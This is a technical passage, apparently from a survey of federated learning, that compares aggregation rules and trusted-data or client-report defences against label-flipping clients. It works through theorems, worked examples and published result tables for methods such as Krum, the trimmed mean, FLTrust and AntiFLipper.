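These rules work best when honest updates are similar, so one remedy is to make the updates more similar before applying the rule. *ProDiGy* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) describes two ways to do this.

In bucketing, the server randomly divides the clients into buckets of *S*, averages the updates within each bucket, and applies a robust rule to the bucket averages. Averaging *S* random updates reduces their variance by a factor of roughly *S*. However, one attacker contaminates a whole bucket, and *n* clients fill only *n*/*S* buckets. Krum then requires *n*/*S* to be larger than 2*f* + 2, where *f* is the number of attackers. With 20 clients, buckets of two lower the number of attackers Krum can tolerate from eight to three.

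In nearest-neighbour mixing, the server replaces each update with the average of the *n* − *f* updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies the aggregation rule. This takes more computation than bucketing because the server must calculate the distance between every pair of updates, but Ergisi and colleagues report that it improves robustness more. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) combines it with the median in tests of label flipping on digits.

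Neither method fully repairs the uneven example. With buckets of two, the median of the five bucket averages is +0.1 however the server pairs the clients. With two buckets of five, it is −0.05, but only because the median of two averages is the plain mean. Nearest-neighbour mixing gives eight clients a value of +0.056 and the two honest clients with dogs −0.144. This shrinks the range of values from 1.8 to 0.2 and brings the median closer to the honest mean, but the median still has the wrong sign because those two clients are outnumbered.

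Bucketing combined with Krum did badly in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. On digits, its average accuracy was 48.4%, compared with 89.6% for plain averaging, and the attack success rate was higher. A likely reason is that some runs had four malicious clients among 20, which is within Krum's own limit but too many once the server groups the clients, even in pairs.

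## When the plain average does better than robust rules

In the one-parameter example with uneven data, the plain mean came closer to the honest mean than any robust rule did. Peng and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If malicious clients can change only their labels, and honest clients' data differ enough, the plain average achieves the smallest error that any rule can guarantee, up to a constant factor.

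### Two distances

The theorem compares how far honest and malicious clients lie from the honest average. Let $g_k$ be client *k*'s gradient at some model and $\bar g$ the average gradient of the honest clients there. Then

$$\xi = \max_{k\ \text{honest}} \|g_k - \bar g\|, \qquad A = \max_{k\ \text{malicious}} \|g_k - \bar g\|$$

where both limits must hold at every possible model. If all honest clients have identical data, ξ is zero, and it grows as their data diverge.

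The plain average of all gradients is $(1-\delta)\,\bar g + \delta\,\bar m$, where $\bar g$ is the average honest gradient and $\bar m$ is the average malicious gradient. It differs from $\bar g$ by $\delta\,(\bar m - \bar g)$, whose norm is at most $\delta A$. Differences between honest clients don't add to this error, because the plain average uses every honest gradient in full.

A robust rule drops or shrinks some honest gradients along with the malicious ones, so its error depends on ξ. Peng and colleagues describe each rule by a constant ρ, such that its output is never further than ρξ from the honest average, whatever the malicious clients send. (This ρ has nothing to do with the poisoned share of a class, for which the letter stood earlier.)

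In the uneven example, the honest mean is −0.144, ξ is 0.856 and A is 0.944. The plain mean is off by 0.1 × 0.944, or about 0.094, and the trimmed mean is off by 0.107. In the IID example, ξ is zero, so any rule with such a guarantee returns exactly the honest gradient, while the plain mean is off by 0.1.

### Why false labels keep A bounded

Softmax regression works like the last layer of a larger network, but directly on the pixel values *a*, so the gradient for output neuron *i* is again $(p_i - y_i)\,a$. A false label changes only $y_i$ and therefore cannot make the gradient arbitrarily long. For *K* classes and non-negative pixel values, Peng and colleagues derive the limit

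$$A \le 2\sqrt{K}\,\|\bar a\|$$

where $\|\bar a\|$ is the length of a client's average image, taken for the client with the longest one.

They did not prove a limit for neural networks, but they measured A while training small ones and found that it stayed bounded. Zheng, Zhang and Liu (2026) later proved a limit for neural networks in *FairMean*, assuming that Γ bounds how strongly the class scores respond to a change in the parameters at every model reached during training. Flipping a share *p* of a client's labels then moves its gradient by at most $\sqrt{2}\,p\,\Gamma$, so the limit for flipping half the labels is half the limit for flipping all of them.

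The honest distance ξ obeys the same upper limit as A in softmax regression. When each class belongs to exactly one honest client, it also has a lower limit. An untrained model gives every class a probability of 1/*K*. On the neuron for "7", the client with the sevens has an error of 1/*K* − 1, and all the others have an error of +1/*K*. With *R* honest clients, this alone makes ξ at least

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{R}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{1}{K}\right)\|\bar a\|$$

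For nine honest clients and ten classes, that is 0.8 times $\|\bar a\|$, while A is at most 6.3 times $\|\bar a\|$. If malicious clients' images are about as bright as everyone else's, A is therefore at most eight times ξ. A and ξ are "of the same order" in this sense, although a factor of eight would matter a great deal in practice. The two were much closer in the experiments, where ξ rose as the data became more uneven and was close to A with one class per client.

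### The error that remains after training

Peng and colleagues measure error by the squared length of the honest average gradient, averaged over all rounds. A value of zero means that no small change to the model would lower the honest clients' loss. Clients send running averages of their recent gradients. After enough rounds, the effects of the starting point and the noise fade, and the following limits remain:

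- With a robust rule, the error is at most 15ρ²ξ².
- With the plain average, it is at most 15δ²A².
- With any rule that cannot identify the malicious clients, some cases leave an error of at least δ² min(A², ξ²)/8.

The first two limits have the same constant, so comparing them only requires comparing ρξ with δA. For any rule, ρ is at least the smaller of δ/(1 − 2δ) and 1. No robust rule has a guarantee once half the clients are malicious.

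With A equal to ξ and constants omitted, the errors in the next table are in units of ξ². The table includes FABA, which removes updates one at a time, each time taking the one furthest from the average of those remaining. It stops when it has removed as many updates as there are malicious clients, then averages the rest.

| Rule | Order of the error | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | δ² | 0.01 | 0.16 |
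| Trimmed mean | δ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 0.016 | 4 |
| FABA | δ²/(1 − 3δ)² | 0.020 | No guarantee |
| Centered clipping | δ | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Lower limit for any rule | δ² | 0.01 | 0.16 |

The trimmed mean's error is about 1.6 times that of the plain average at δ = 0.1, and 25 times at δ = 0.4. With ten clients and δ = 0.4, the trimmed mean discards the four highest and four lowest values and averages the remaining two, so it loses most of the information from honest clients.

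Ignoring constants makes the trimmed mean look better, because its proven ρ contains a factor of 3 and another of up to $\sqrt{R}$. But those factors may only reflect a loose proof. In the uneven example, the trimmed mean's actual error was exactly δ/(1 − 2δ) times ξ, which is the smallest constant possible.

Robust rules do better than the plain average when honest clients are similar. By the orders in the table, the trimmed mean has the smaller error when A exceeds 1.25ξ at δ = 0.1, or 5ξ at δ = 0.4. IID data favours robust rules because ξ is small and A is not.

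### Why no rule escapes the lower limit

The proof compares two situations that look the same to the server. Suppose one of ten clients is malicious, and nine clients' labels pull the model in one direction while the tenth's pull it in another. In the first situation, the tenth client is the attacker and all the honest clients agree. In the second, the tenth client is honest but has unusual data, and one of the other nine is an attacker that has relabelled its examples to match the majority.

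The server receives the same ten updates in both situations, so a rule that treats all clients alike produces the same model. But the honest clients all share the majority's loss in the first situation, while one of the nine has a different loss in the second. Peng and colleagues choose the losses so that the average gradients of the honest clients in the two situations differ by δ*c* at every model, where *c* is the smaller of A and ξ. Whatever model the rule produces, at least one of these two gradients therefore has a length of δ*c*/2 or more.

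Clustering defences have the same limit because they also use only the updates. A server with its own trusted images could use them to tell which situation it is in.

The limit describes a worst case, in which a malicious client looks exactly like an honest one. In practice, flipped updates often leave a recognizable pattern in the last layer, and a defence that detects it can do better than the plain average even on quite uneven data.

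### Ten clients, one malicious

Peng and colleagues tested the theory with ten clients, one of which flipped all its labels. They trained softmax regression and a two-layer network on MNIST, and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The attacker used either the fixed permutation of all labels or the dynamic flip. The rules were the plain average, trimmed mean, centered clipping, FABA and LFighter, with these results:

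| Data | Softmax regression | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| IID | All close to the accuracy without an attack, but the plain average visibly lower | All close to it, except centered clipping on CIFAR-10 under the dynamic flip |
| Moderately uneven (α = 1) | FABA and LFighter best | All close to it on MNIST; plain average, FABA and LFighter best on CIFAR-10 |
| One class per client | Plain average best | Plain average best; trimmed mean failed |

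With two or three malicious clients, the neural networks' accuracy fell under every rule, but the plain average still generally gave the highest accuracy when each client held data from one class.

In the one-class setting, with ten clients and ten classes, the attacker holds every training image of one class. No honest client can teach the model that class, so every rule should lose about ten points of accuracy, and all of them did score well below the model trained without an attack. Since no rule could protect the attacked class, the plain average must have done better by keeping more of the nine classes that honest clients held. The robust rules lost some of those classes by discarding unusual updates.

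### Skew and flipping probability

The MNIST experiment that varied both α and the flipping probability covers the range between these settings, and it also tested the four other rules. The table gives the two-layer network's accuracy, first with no flipped labels and then with all of the malicious client's labels flipped:

| α | Plain average | Centered clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
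|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94.4% / 94.2% | 93.9% / 93.8% | 94.1% / 94.2% | 94.2% / 94.4% | 94.3% / 93.7% |
| 1 | 94.4% / 94.2% | 93.6% / 94.0% | 93.9% / 94.1% | 93.6% / 94.3% | 94.0% / 92.7% |
| 0.1 | 94.1% / 83.3% | 92.5% / 83.1% | 94.0% / 94.3% | 91.7% / 94.5% | 91.3% / 80.5% |
| 0.05 | 94.7% / 85.7% | 93.2% / 89.5% | 89.8% / 93.8% | 86.2% / 93.7% | 87.6% / 81.1% |
| 0.03 | 94.3% / 83.1% | 93.0% / 81.5% | 86.3% / 74.4% | 85.2% / 94.0% | 85.2% / 75.1% |
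| 0.01 | 94.6% / 85.1% | 91.6% / 82.8% | 86.8% / 77.3% | 86.8% / 81.6% | 80.1% / 72.6% |

The plain average came first in 21 of the 36 combinations of α and flipping probability, LFighter in 11 and FABA in 4. The plain average led at one of the six flipping probabilities when α was 5, and at one more with each step down in α, until it led at all six when α was 0.01. Under full flipping, it came first only at α = 0.01, and the best robust rule beat it by 8 to 11 points at α = 0.1, 0.05 and 0.03. At α = 5 and α = 1, most gaps were well under a point and no spread between runs was reported, so the rankings at those two values mean little.

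LFighter and FABA sometimes did better under attack than without one. At α = 0.03, LFighter's accuracy stayed between 83% and 85% when the attacker flipped up to 80% of its labels, but rose to 94% when the attacker flipped all of them. A plausible explanation is that LFighter always excludes a client, and it excluded an honest one with rare digits until full flipping made the attacker stand out most.

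The best choice of rule depends on how many labels the attacker flips, which the server cannot observe. At α = 0.03, LFighter and the plain average had the same worst result, 83.1%, but LFighter's occurred when the attacker flipped 80% of the labels and the plain average's when it flipped all of them. With no attack, LFighter scored nine points lower than the plain average.

Peng and colleagues recommend the plain average when clients' data are uneven enough, or when false labels disturb the gradients about as much as differences among honest clients do. Their figures support a narrower recommendation. On very uneven data, the plain average is the better choice if attacks are rare or partial, but a successful filter does much better against a client that flips all its labels, unless the data are extremely uneven.

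### A small gradient can hide a lost class

The theorems bound the length of a gradient, which is a poor guide to source-class recall. In the idealized calculation for IID data, the squared distance between honest and malicious clients' errors on a source-class picture is 2. Once training converges, the honest clients' errors are −δ and +δ, with a squared length of 2δ². This equals δ²A², the order given in the theorem. As δ grows, the gradient lengthens smoothly, but recall for clear images changes only at δ = 1/2.

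The constant of 15 weakens the guarantee further. A model that confidently calls every dog a cat has errors of −1 and +1 on each dog, which give a squared length of A². The theorem's limit, 15δ²A², exceeds this once δ is above about 26%. Above that fraction, the plain average can meet its guarantee even if the model recognizes no dogs. The formula remains valid for any δ below 1, but "order-optimal regardless of the fraction" doesn't mean that the model still works at high fractions.

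The experiments don't fill this gap because most have 10% malicious clients, none has more than 30%, and all report only overall accuracy. In tests by Tolpegin and colleagues, which used plain averaging on IID data, recall for the dog class fell to zero when 40% of clients were malicious.

### Attackers who can send anything

The case for the plain average no longer holds if malicious clients can write their own updates, because A then has no limit. An attacker who runs the normal training code but can replace the images as well as the labels is weaker than this, but stronger than one who only flips labels. In *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) proved that robust rules are not excessive against such an attacker. For a broad class of smooth losses, the trimmed mean combined with momentum leaves an error of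 order δζ², where ζ² is the average squared distance of honest gradients from their mean. No first-order method can guarantee a better order against poisoned data.

Errors of order δζ² and δ²ξ² are equivalent in the worst case, where a share δ of clients holds unusual data and the rest hold similar data. Here ξ is the largest honest distance and ζ² is the average squared distance, so ζ² is roughly δξ² and δζ² is roughly δ²ξ². Both results therefore give the same best achievable order, but they differ on whether the plain average achieves it. It does so only while A stays small.

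Farhadkhani and colleagues also compared poisoning all the data of a few clients with spreading the same share of bad data across every client. When honest clients' data differ, concentrating the bad data is the stronger attack, because the error it causes grows with the differences between clients, while the error from spreading it depends only on the variation within each client's data.

How much an attacker gains from choosing the images depends on the system. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved that poisoned data can reproduce every gradient attack in a certain kind of personalized federated learning, provided the system reliably learns a good model for each client when given enough honest data. This doesn't contradict the bound on A, which assumes that the attacker doesn't change the images.

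Poisoned data and arbitrary updates also differ in how they affect performance on new data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) examines how much the trained model's loss can change when one honest example changes, which limits the gap between training loss and loss on unseen examples. The analysis assumes convex losses and a robust rule that averages the most mutually consistent group of gradients. With *f* malicious clients among *n*, poisoned data add instability of order $f/(n-f)$. Arbitrary updates add instability of at least order $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$ when a third or more of clients are malicious. If 40% of clients are malicious (δ = 0.4), these values are 0.67 and 1.41, ignoring constants. Part of the reason is that a client with full control can watch the others and change its behaviour during training, whereas poisoned data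 stay fixed.

Peng and colleagues analysed only how well training fits the honest clients' existing data. Their comparison of rules could have a different result on new images, where differences in stability also matter.

### Networks without a server

The same four researchers extended the result to networks without a server in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026). Each client takes a training step, sends its model to its neighbours, and combines their models with its own. The plain version uses a weighted mean in which the weights each client assigns add up to one, as do the weights its own model receives. For example, a client in the middle of a long line gives a third of the weight to each neighbour's model and a third to its own.

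The weighted mean's remaining error is again of order $\delta^2A^2$, whatever the shape of the network. A robust rule's error depends on $\delta_{\max}$, the largest malicious share among any honest client's neighbours, counting the client itself. When $A$ and $\xi$ are of the same order, the best robust rules of the kind analysed have an error of order $\delta_{\max}^2\xi^2$. Robust rules also need the honest clients to be well connected to one another.

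The experiments had one malicious client in ten and three network shapes:

| Network | Largest local share | Result when clients hold different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Densely connected | 1/9 | Weighted mean among the best |
| Line, with the malicious client between two honest groups | – | Weighted mean best; most robust rules dropped sharply |
| Fan, with honest clients in a line and the malicious client linked to all | 1/3 | Weighted mean best; trimmed mean and FABA dropped sharply |

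On the fan, the orders differ by a factor of (1/3)² / (1/10)², or about 11. In the dense network they differ by a factor of only about 1.2, and the weighted mean had no clear lead there. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger image dataset, the weighted mean did slightly worse than RFA, a rule based on the geometric median. Robust rules also did better than the weighted mean in the dense network when the data were IID or moderately uneven, and on the fan when the data were IID.

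The line topology shows most clearly why a robust rule can do worse than the weighted mean. Models can pass between the two honest groups only through the malicious client. That client has false labels but still averages its neighbours' models as agreed, so under the weighted mean it relays what each group has learned. A rule that ignores the malicious client cuts the network in two, and neither group learns the other's classes. The weighted mean would also fail if the attacker stopped relaying models, but that would be a different attack from label flipping.

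### Fairness between clients

Even without an attack, a model built by plain averaging can work well for most clients and badly for a few. Fairness methods address this by giving more weight to clients with a high loss. False labels also raise a client's loss, so these methods can amplify a label-flipping attack.

FairMean, the method by Zheng and colleagues, keeps the average but multiplies each client's gradient by a weight with a fixed ceiling:

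$$1 + \kappa\,\frac{z}{z+\tau}$$

where *z* is the client's loss, κ sets the ceiling and τ is the loss at which the extra weight reaches half its maximum. With κ = τ = 1, a client with a loss of 0.1 gets a weight of 1.09, one with a loss of 1 gets 1.5, and none can exceed 2.

This protection for disadvantaged clients weakens the guarantee against attackers. The average can be off by up to δ[(1 + κ)A + 2κG], where *G* is an upper bound on the length of honest gradients. If κ is 1 and *G* equals A, this limit is 4δA instead of δA, so the squared error can be 16 times as large. The squared error still shrinks with δ², as it does for the plain average.

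Zheng and colleagues tested FairMean with two malicious clients among ten. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, with the attackers changing each label *c* to 9 − *c*, honest clients had these accuracies:

| Method | No attack, average | No attack, worst client | Attack, average | Attack, worst client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average (FedAvg) | 71.5% | 54.6% | 60.0% | 33.0% |
| q-FFL (weight grows with loss, no ceiling) | 67.9% | 57.2% | 62.7% | 38.4% |
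| q-FFL with trimmed mean | 67.9% | 57.2% | 34.3% | 8.7% |
| FedMGDA+ (equalizes the lengths of updates) | 70.3% | 54.4% | 63.1% | 49.0% |
| FairMean | 70.2% | 55.9% | 61.4% | 51.0% |

FairMean had the highest accuracy for the worst-served client and the smallest variance between clients under both types of flip on both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, though it did not always have the best average accuracy. It improved accuracy for the worst-served client by 18 points over FedAvg and had little downside when nobody attacked.

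Adding the trimmed mean to q-FFL lowered average accuracy under attack by 28 points, which independently supports the theory at twice the usual fraction of malicious clients. Without an attack, q-FFL's figures are identical with and without trimming, so the trimming apparently had no effect there. The comparison may therefore even understate how much accuracy a server would lose if it had to trim all the time.

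At α = 0.1, most clients hold only a few classes, so the worst client's accuracy roughly indicates how well the model handles rare classes. The plain average did poorly on that measure even where it beat the trimmed mean by a wide margin. FairMean's ceiling depends on each client calculating its own weight correctly, which a client that only flips labels still does. A client that alters its software can send any weight.

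## Checks that use trusted data or client reports

The lower limit that Peng and colleagues proved applies to any server that sees only the clients' updates. A server can get around this limit by labelling some examples of its own and testing the updates against them, or by asking each client how well the shared model fits that client's data. Labelled examples take effort to produce and must resemble the clients' data. Reports take very little effort to collect, but a malicious client can falsify its own.

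### Comparing updates with one the server trusts

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, gave the server a small clean dataset for the same task, which they call the root dataset. Their default size was 100 examples. Each round works as follows:

1. The clients train as usual and return their updates $\Delta_k$.
2. The server trains its own copy of the shared model on the root dataset in the same way, which gives an update $\Delta_0$.
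3. For each client, the server computes the cosine similarity $c_k$ between $\Delta_k$ and $\Delta_0$. The client's trust score is $c_k$ if that is positive and zero otherwise.
4. The server stretches or shrinks every client's update to the length of $\Delta_0$, then averages the results with the trust scores as weights:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_k \max(0, c_k)} \sum_k \max(0, c_k)\, \frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_k\|}\, \Delta_k$$

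If four clients have similarities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2, FLTrust gives them weights of 50%, 40%, 10% and 0%. The server leaves its own update out of the average because 100 examples are too few to train a model well. On handwritten digits divided unevenly among clients, a model trained on the root dataset alone misclassified 21% of test images, compared with 5% for FLTrust.

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust with 20% of clients permuting all their labels. The test errors were:

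| Dataset | Plain average, no attack | Plain average, attack | Median, attack | FLTrust, no attack | FLTrust, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, IID | 4% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Digits, uneven | 4% | 6% | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, uneven | 10% | 14% | 21% | 11% | 11% |
| CIFAR-10, uneven | 16% | 21% | 45% | 18% | 18% |
| Activity from phone sensors | 3% | 17% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Tissue images, uneven | 10% | 12% | 13% | 10% | 12% |

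The attack raised FLTrust's error on only one dataset, by two points. The plain average also did fairly well, with its error rising by more than five points only on the phone-sensor data. The attackers flipped every class and the table gives overall error, so these results don't show how FLTrust handles an attack on a single class.

FLTrust doesn't need an honest majority, because the server uses the root dataset to judge the direction of each client's update. It still worked when 90% of clients were malicious in a test on digits split unevenly among clients. Cao and colleagues also proved that the trained model stays within a bounded distance of the best possible one, however many clients are malicious. The bound tightens as the root dataset grows. But the proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have. It also assumes that the root dataset and every client's data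 come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover non-IID data.

### What the root dataset must contain

One hundred labels are cheap for many tasks. Google has employees type on Gboard to produce clean data for next-word prediction, and a company building a digit recognizer can pay people to label some images of digits. Labels cost more when only a specialist can supply them, as with medical images.

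The mix of classes matters more than the size. Cao and colleagues drew a growing share of the 100 examples from one class and spread the rest over the others. With 20% of clients flipping labels, FLTrust's test error was:

| Share of root dataset from one class | Digits, IID | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 4% | 11% | 18% |
| 40% | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| 60% | 5% | 12% | 24% |
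| 80% | 78% | 14% | 90% |
| 100% | 84% | 90% | 90% |

When one class makes up 80% of the root dataset, the other nine have about two examples each. That was too few on CIFAR-10, where the error was 90% with or without an attack, the same as for random guessing. A moderate imbalance did little harm, so the server needs only a rough idea of the overall class mix. But it does need correct labels, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if an insider poisons the root dataset or if the examples come from the open internet.

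### Where a whole-update comparison falls short

Like Krum, FLTrust compares entire updates, so it can miss a change that affects only two output neurons in a large network. Jebreel and colleagues compared the honest and flipped updates for one ResNet-18 client and found that they were only 0.41° apart. The two updates' angles to the server's update can therefore differ by at most 0.41°, so their trust scores would differ by less than 0.01.

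Uneven data can defeat FLTrust even in a small network. Li and colleagues tracked the weights it gave 20 clients while five of them relabelled the digit 5 as 8. With IID data, the malicious clients' weight fell steadily and reached zero by round 90 of 100. When each client drew 90% of its data from a few classes, the malicious clients still had a tenth of the total weight in the last round, and the model recognized no 5s.

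The honest clients' weights also diverged. Li and colleagues explain that a client whose data resemble the root dataset gets a high score in every round, while a client with an unusual mix of data contributes little. This may be why recall of the digit 8 also fell to zero, although nobody had relabelled any 8s.

FLTrust can reduce an attack's success even when malicious clients have positive trust scores. In the sketch experiment by Perifanis and Pavlidis, FLTrust with 1,000 root images cut the attack success rate from 12.6% to 0.8%. The three malicious clients kept positive scores because most of their data was clean.

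### Scoring clients class by class

Li and colleagues' own defence, the honest-score scheme, uses trusted data to look for damage in each class separately. In every round, the server does the following:

1. Test the shared model on the trusted examples and record its accuracy on each class. The risk of a class is one minus this accuracy.
2. Test each client's newly trained model in the same way.
3. Multiply the client's accuracy on each class by the risk of that class and add up the results. The total is the client's honest score.
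4. Average the updates of the highest-scoring clients and leave out the rest.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with three classes. The shared model does worst on class 1, which may be a sign of an attack there:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Average accuracy | Honest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.43 | | |
| Client A's accuracy | 71% | 82% | 65% | 72.7% | 1.19 |
| Client B's accuracy | 41% | 80% | 97% | 72.7% | 1.09 |

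The two clients are equally accurate overall, so a check on average accuracy could not distinguish them. The honest score ranks client A first because it is more accurate on the affected class.

The researchers compared the scheme with FLTrust on very uneven data, with 25% malicious clients. On Fashion-MNIST, the attackers relabelled sandals as bags.

| Data | Share from favoured classes | Attacked-class recall, FLTrust | Attacked-class recall, honest score | Overall accuracy, FLTrust | Overall accuracy, honest score |
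|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 80% | 0% | 65% | 73.7% | 87.2% |
| Digits | 90% | 0% | 66% | 72.5% | 88.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 80% | 23% | 78% | 69.1% | 76.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90% | 11% | 77% | 60.2% | 75.6% |

The scheme also kept recall of sandals between 71% and 78% as the malicious share varied from 15% to 35%. These are large gains over FLTrust, but Li and colleagues did not test the plain average on uneven data. That comparison is important because the plain average can beat robust rules when data are very uneven.

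The scheme requires more of the server than FLTrust does. Li and colleagues used trusted examples equal to 5% of the training data, or 3,000 images for the digits, which is 30 times FLTrust's default. The server must also know how many clients are malicious to decide how many updates to keep.

An honest client can also score badly. If the shared model does poorly on sandals, a client that has none will probably return a model that also does poorly on them, and the server may exclude it. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that all clients hold similarly varied data. Some classes are hard even without an attack, so their risk is always high. The scheme didn't protect all of these classes. On the less skewed Fashion-MNIST data, recall of shirts was only 23%, compared with 40% for plain averaging on IID data without an attack.

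### Judging updates against others from the same round

When clients have uneven data, an honest update can lower the shared model's accuracy if the server applies it alone, even if it helps once combined with others. A server that accepts only updates that improve accuracy on trusted data can therefore reject honest ones. To avoid this, *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* (Shrestha and Joshi, 2026) compares each update with the others in its round.

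The server applies each update on its own to the shared model and measures the change in accuracy, $g_k$, on 1,000 labelled images. It finds the median change *m* and the median distance from *m*, called MAD, and computes

$$z_k = \frac{g_k - m}{1.4826 \cdot \text{MAD}}$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the changes follow a normal distribution. The server rejects an update if $z_k$ is below −3.5. If the median update lowers accuracy by two points and the MAD is one point, an update that lowers accuracy by six points scores −2.7 and passes, while one that lowers it by ten points scores −5.4 and fails.

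A second test compares the update's direction and length with those of other clients' updates. An update of ordinary length passes if its cosine similarity to the coordinate-wise median of the round's updates is at least 0.1. The server also keeps a trust score for each client, based on both tests, the client's past results and how often it has recently taken part. The server combines the accepted updates with a trimmed mean weighted by trust.

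Shrestha and Joshi ran this on handwritten digits with 50 clients, ten per round, and 20% of clients changing every label to the next digit. They repeated each setting five times:

| Rule | Final accuracy, α = 0.5 | Final accuracy, α = 0.1 | Malicious updates accepted | Honest updates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 72.8% | 79.6% | All | All |
| Trimmed mean | 77.5% | 89.4% | All | All |
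| Weights from the current round's accuracy test | 98.4% | 96.5% | All | All |
| Weights from the trust score | 98.4% | 96.4% | All | All |
| Trust score and screening | 98.4% | 95.3% | 4.2% / 11.5% | 90.3% / 76.9% |

In the last row, the first acceptance rate in each pair is for α = 0.5 and the second is for α = 0.1. The figures for the plain average and trimmed mean at α = 0.5 are unreliable because their standard deviations between runs are 33 and 28 points. This would fit the earlier finding that final accuracy can depend heavily on which clients take part in the last rounds.

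Reducing the weight of suspicious updates was enough to protect the model. Rejecting them as well did not improve accuracy, and at α = 0.1 it lowered accuracy by more than a point because the server also discarded almost a quarter of the honest updates. Even with no attackers, the server discarded about a tenth of the updates at α = 0.5. Shrestha and Joshi argue that explicit rejection is still useful because some systems pay or credit clients for each accepted update, and a malicious client should not earn a reward.

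The study doesn't report which honest clients had their updates rejected. If most of them held unusual classes, rejection would do more harm than the average accuracy shows. Shrestha and Joshi did not vary the thresholds, and classifying handwritten digits is an easy task, so the rejection rates may not apply to other systems.

### Asking clients to test the shared model

Sameera and colleagues assume that the first rounds are free of attackers, so the server needs no labelled data. Defences that use client reports require neither that assumption nor labelled data at the server. An early example, *BaFFLe* (2020), targets backdoors. It has a changing group of clients test each new shared model on their own data and vote on whether to accept it. Because the clients judge the combined model rather than individual updates, a rejection also discards the updates from honest clients in that round.

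Rahman and colleagues use reports to find the malicious clients themselves. In the first version of AntiFLipper, from 2025, each client reported one number, the shared model's accuracy on that client's labelled data. If a client has labelled its trucks as ships, a reasonably good model's predictions won't match those labels, so the reported accuracy will be low. The server compared each report with the average and changed the client's trust score in proportion to the squared difference. It eventually excluded clients whose scores stayed low.

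This method caught attackers more easily when they waited until halfway through training, because the shared model had already learned the true labels. But raw accuracy is an unreliable sign of an attack when data is uneven across clients. Some classes are harder to classify than others, so a client with many cat images will report lower accuracy than one with many ship images, even if both are honest.

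Rahman and colleagues measured this effect without any attackers. Using raw accuracy reports, the server excluded an average of 16.0 of 20 honest clients at α = 0.5, and 18.3 at α = 0.1. One exclusion may lead to others, because the model then trains on fewer examples of the excluded client's classes, and other clients with those classes report lower accuracy.

### Correcting for each client's class mix

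The revised AntiFLipper asks for more detail and adjusts for difficulty. Each round has these steps:

1. The server sends out the shared model. Before training, each client tests it on its own data and counts, for every label, how many examples it has and how many the model classifies correctly.
2. The client trains as usual and returns its update with the counts.
3. The server pools the counts, giving more weight to trusted clients, and estimates the model's accuracy $\hat A_i$ on each class *i*.
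4. For each client *k*, with a share $\pi_{ki}$ of its examples labelled *i*, the server computes the accuracy that an honest client with that mix should report. It subtracts this from the reported accuracy $a_k$:

$$r_k = a_k - \sum_i \pi_{ki}\, \hat A_i$$

5. A negative $r_k$ is a shortfall, and it lowers the client's trust.
6. As a second check, the server compares the direction of the client's last-layer update with the coordinate-wise median of all last-layer updates.
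7. The server excludes clients that it judges to be malicious, but never more than 40% of the federation, and averages the remaining models by trust.

Suppose the shared model correctly classifies 50% of cats and 90% of ships, automobiles and trucks. It mistakes the other 10% of automobiles for trucks. Two clients have 100 images each. The honest client has 80 cats and 20 ships. The malicious client has 60 ships and 40 automobiles, and has relabelled all the automobiles as trucks.

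| | Honest client | Malicious client |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on first group | 40 of 80 cats | 54 of 60 ships |
| Correct on second group | 18 of 20 ships | 4 of 40 "trucks" |
| Reported accuracy | 58% | 58% |
| Expected accuracy for this mix | 58% | 90% |
| Difference | 0 | −32 points |

The first version would have lowered both clients' trust by the same amount if the average client reported more than 58%. The corrected version doesn't lower the honest client's trust at all, because its result is exactly what would be expected with so many cats in its data.

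This works only if the server has good estimates for each class, but the malicious client's own counts go into those estimates. Suppose the 40 false "trucks" make up 60% of all examples labelled "truck", after weighting by trust. The estimated accuracy on trucks then falls from 90% to 42%, the client's expected accuracy falls to about 71%, and its shortfall shrinks from 32 points to 13. As the client loses trust, its counts affect the estimate less, so the shortfall should grow again. Very uneven data make this problem worse, since one client may hold most of a class's examples.

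Partial flipping also makes the shortfall smaller, so the server needs more rounds to be sure. A client that relabels a random half of its images has, on average, half the shortfall.

The last-layer check uses a client's last-layer update instead of its report, since false labels push the neurons for the source and target classes in the wrong direction. Rahman and colleagues set a cautious threshold for the check because uneven data also make honest clients' last-layer updates differ.

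### AntiFLipper compared with other defences

The main comparison used CIFAR-10 with moderately uneven data (α = 1). Eight of the 20 clients flipped all their labels. Accuracy averaged over three runs was:

| Method | Accuracy | Extra information the server needs |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 44.2% | None |
| Median | 57.9% | None |
| LFighter | 59.0% | None |
| Multi-Krum | 60.8% | Number of malicious clients |
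| FLTrust | 69.2% | Labelled examples |
| AntiFLipper | 72.0% | Class counts and correct predictions from clients |

The two methods that had information about how well the model fits real labels did best. LFighter, which clusters clients by two output neurons, found only 46% of the attackers here, though it had found all of them on IID data. AntiFLipper found every attacker in both settings and excluded no honest clients. At α = 1, it achieved the same result when attackers flipped only part of their data, when half the clients took part in each round, and when attackers sent false reports.

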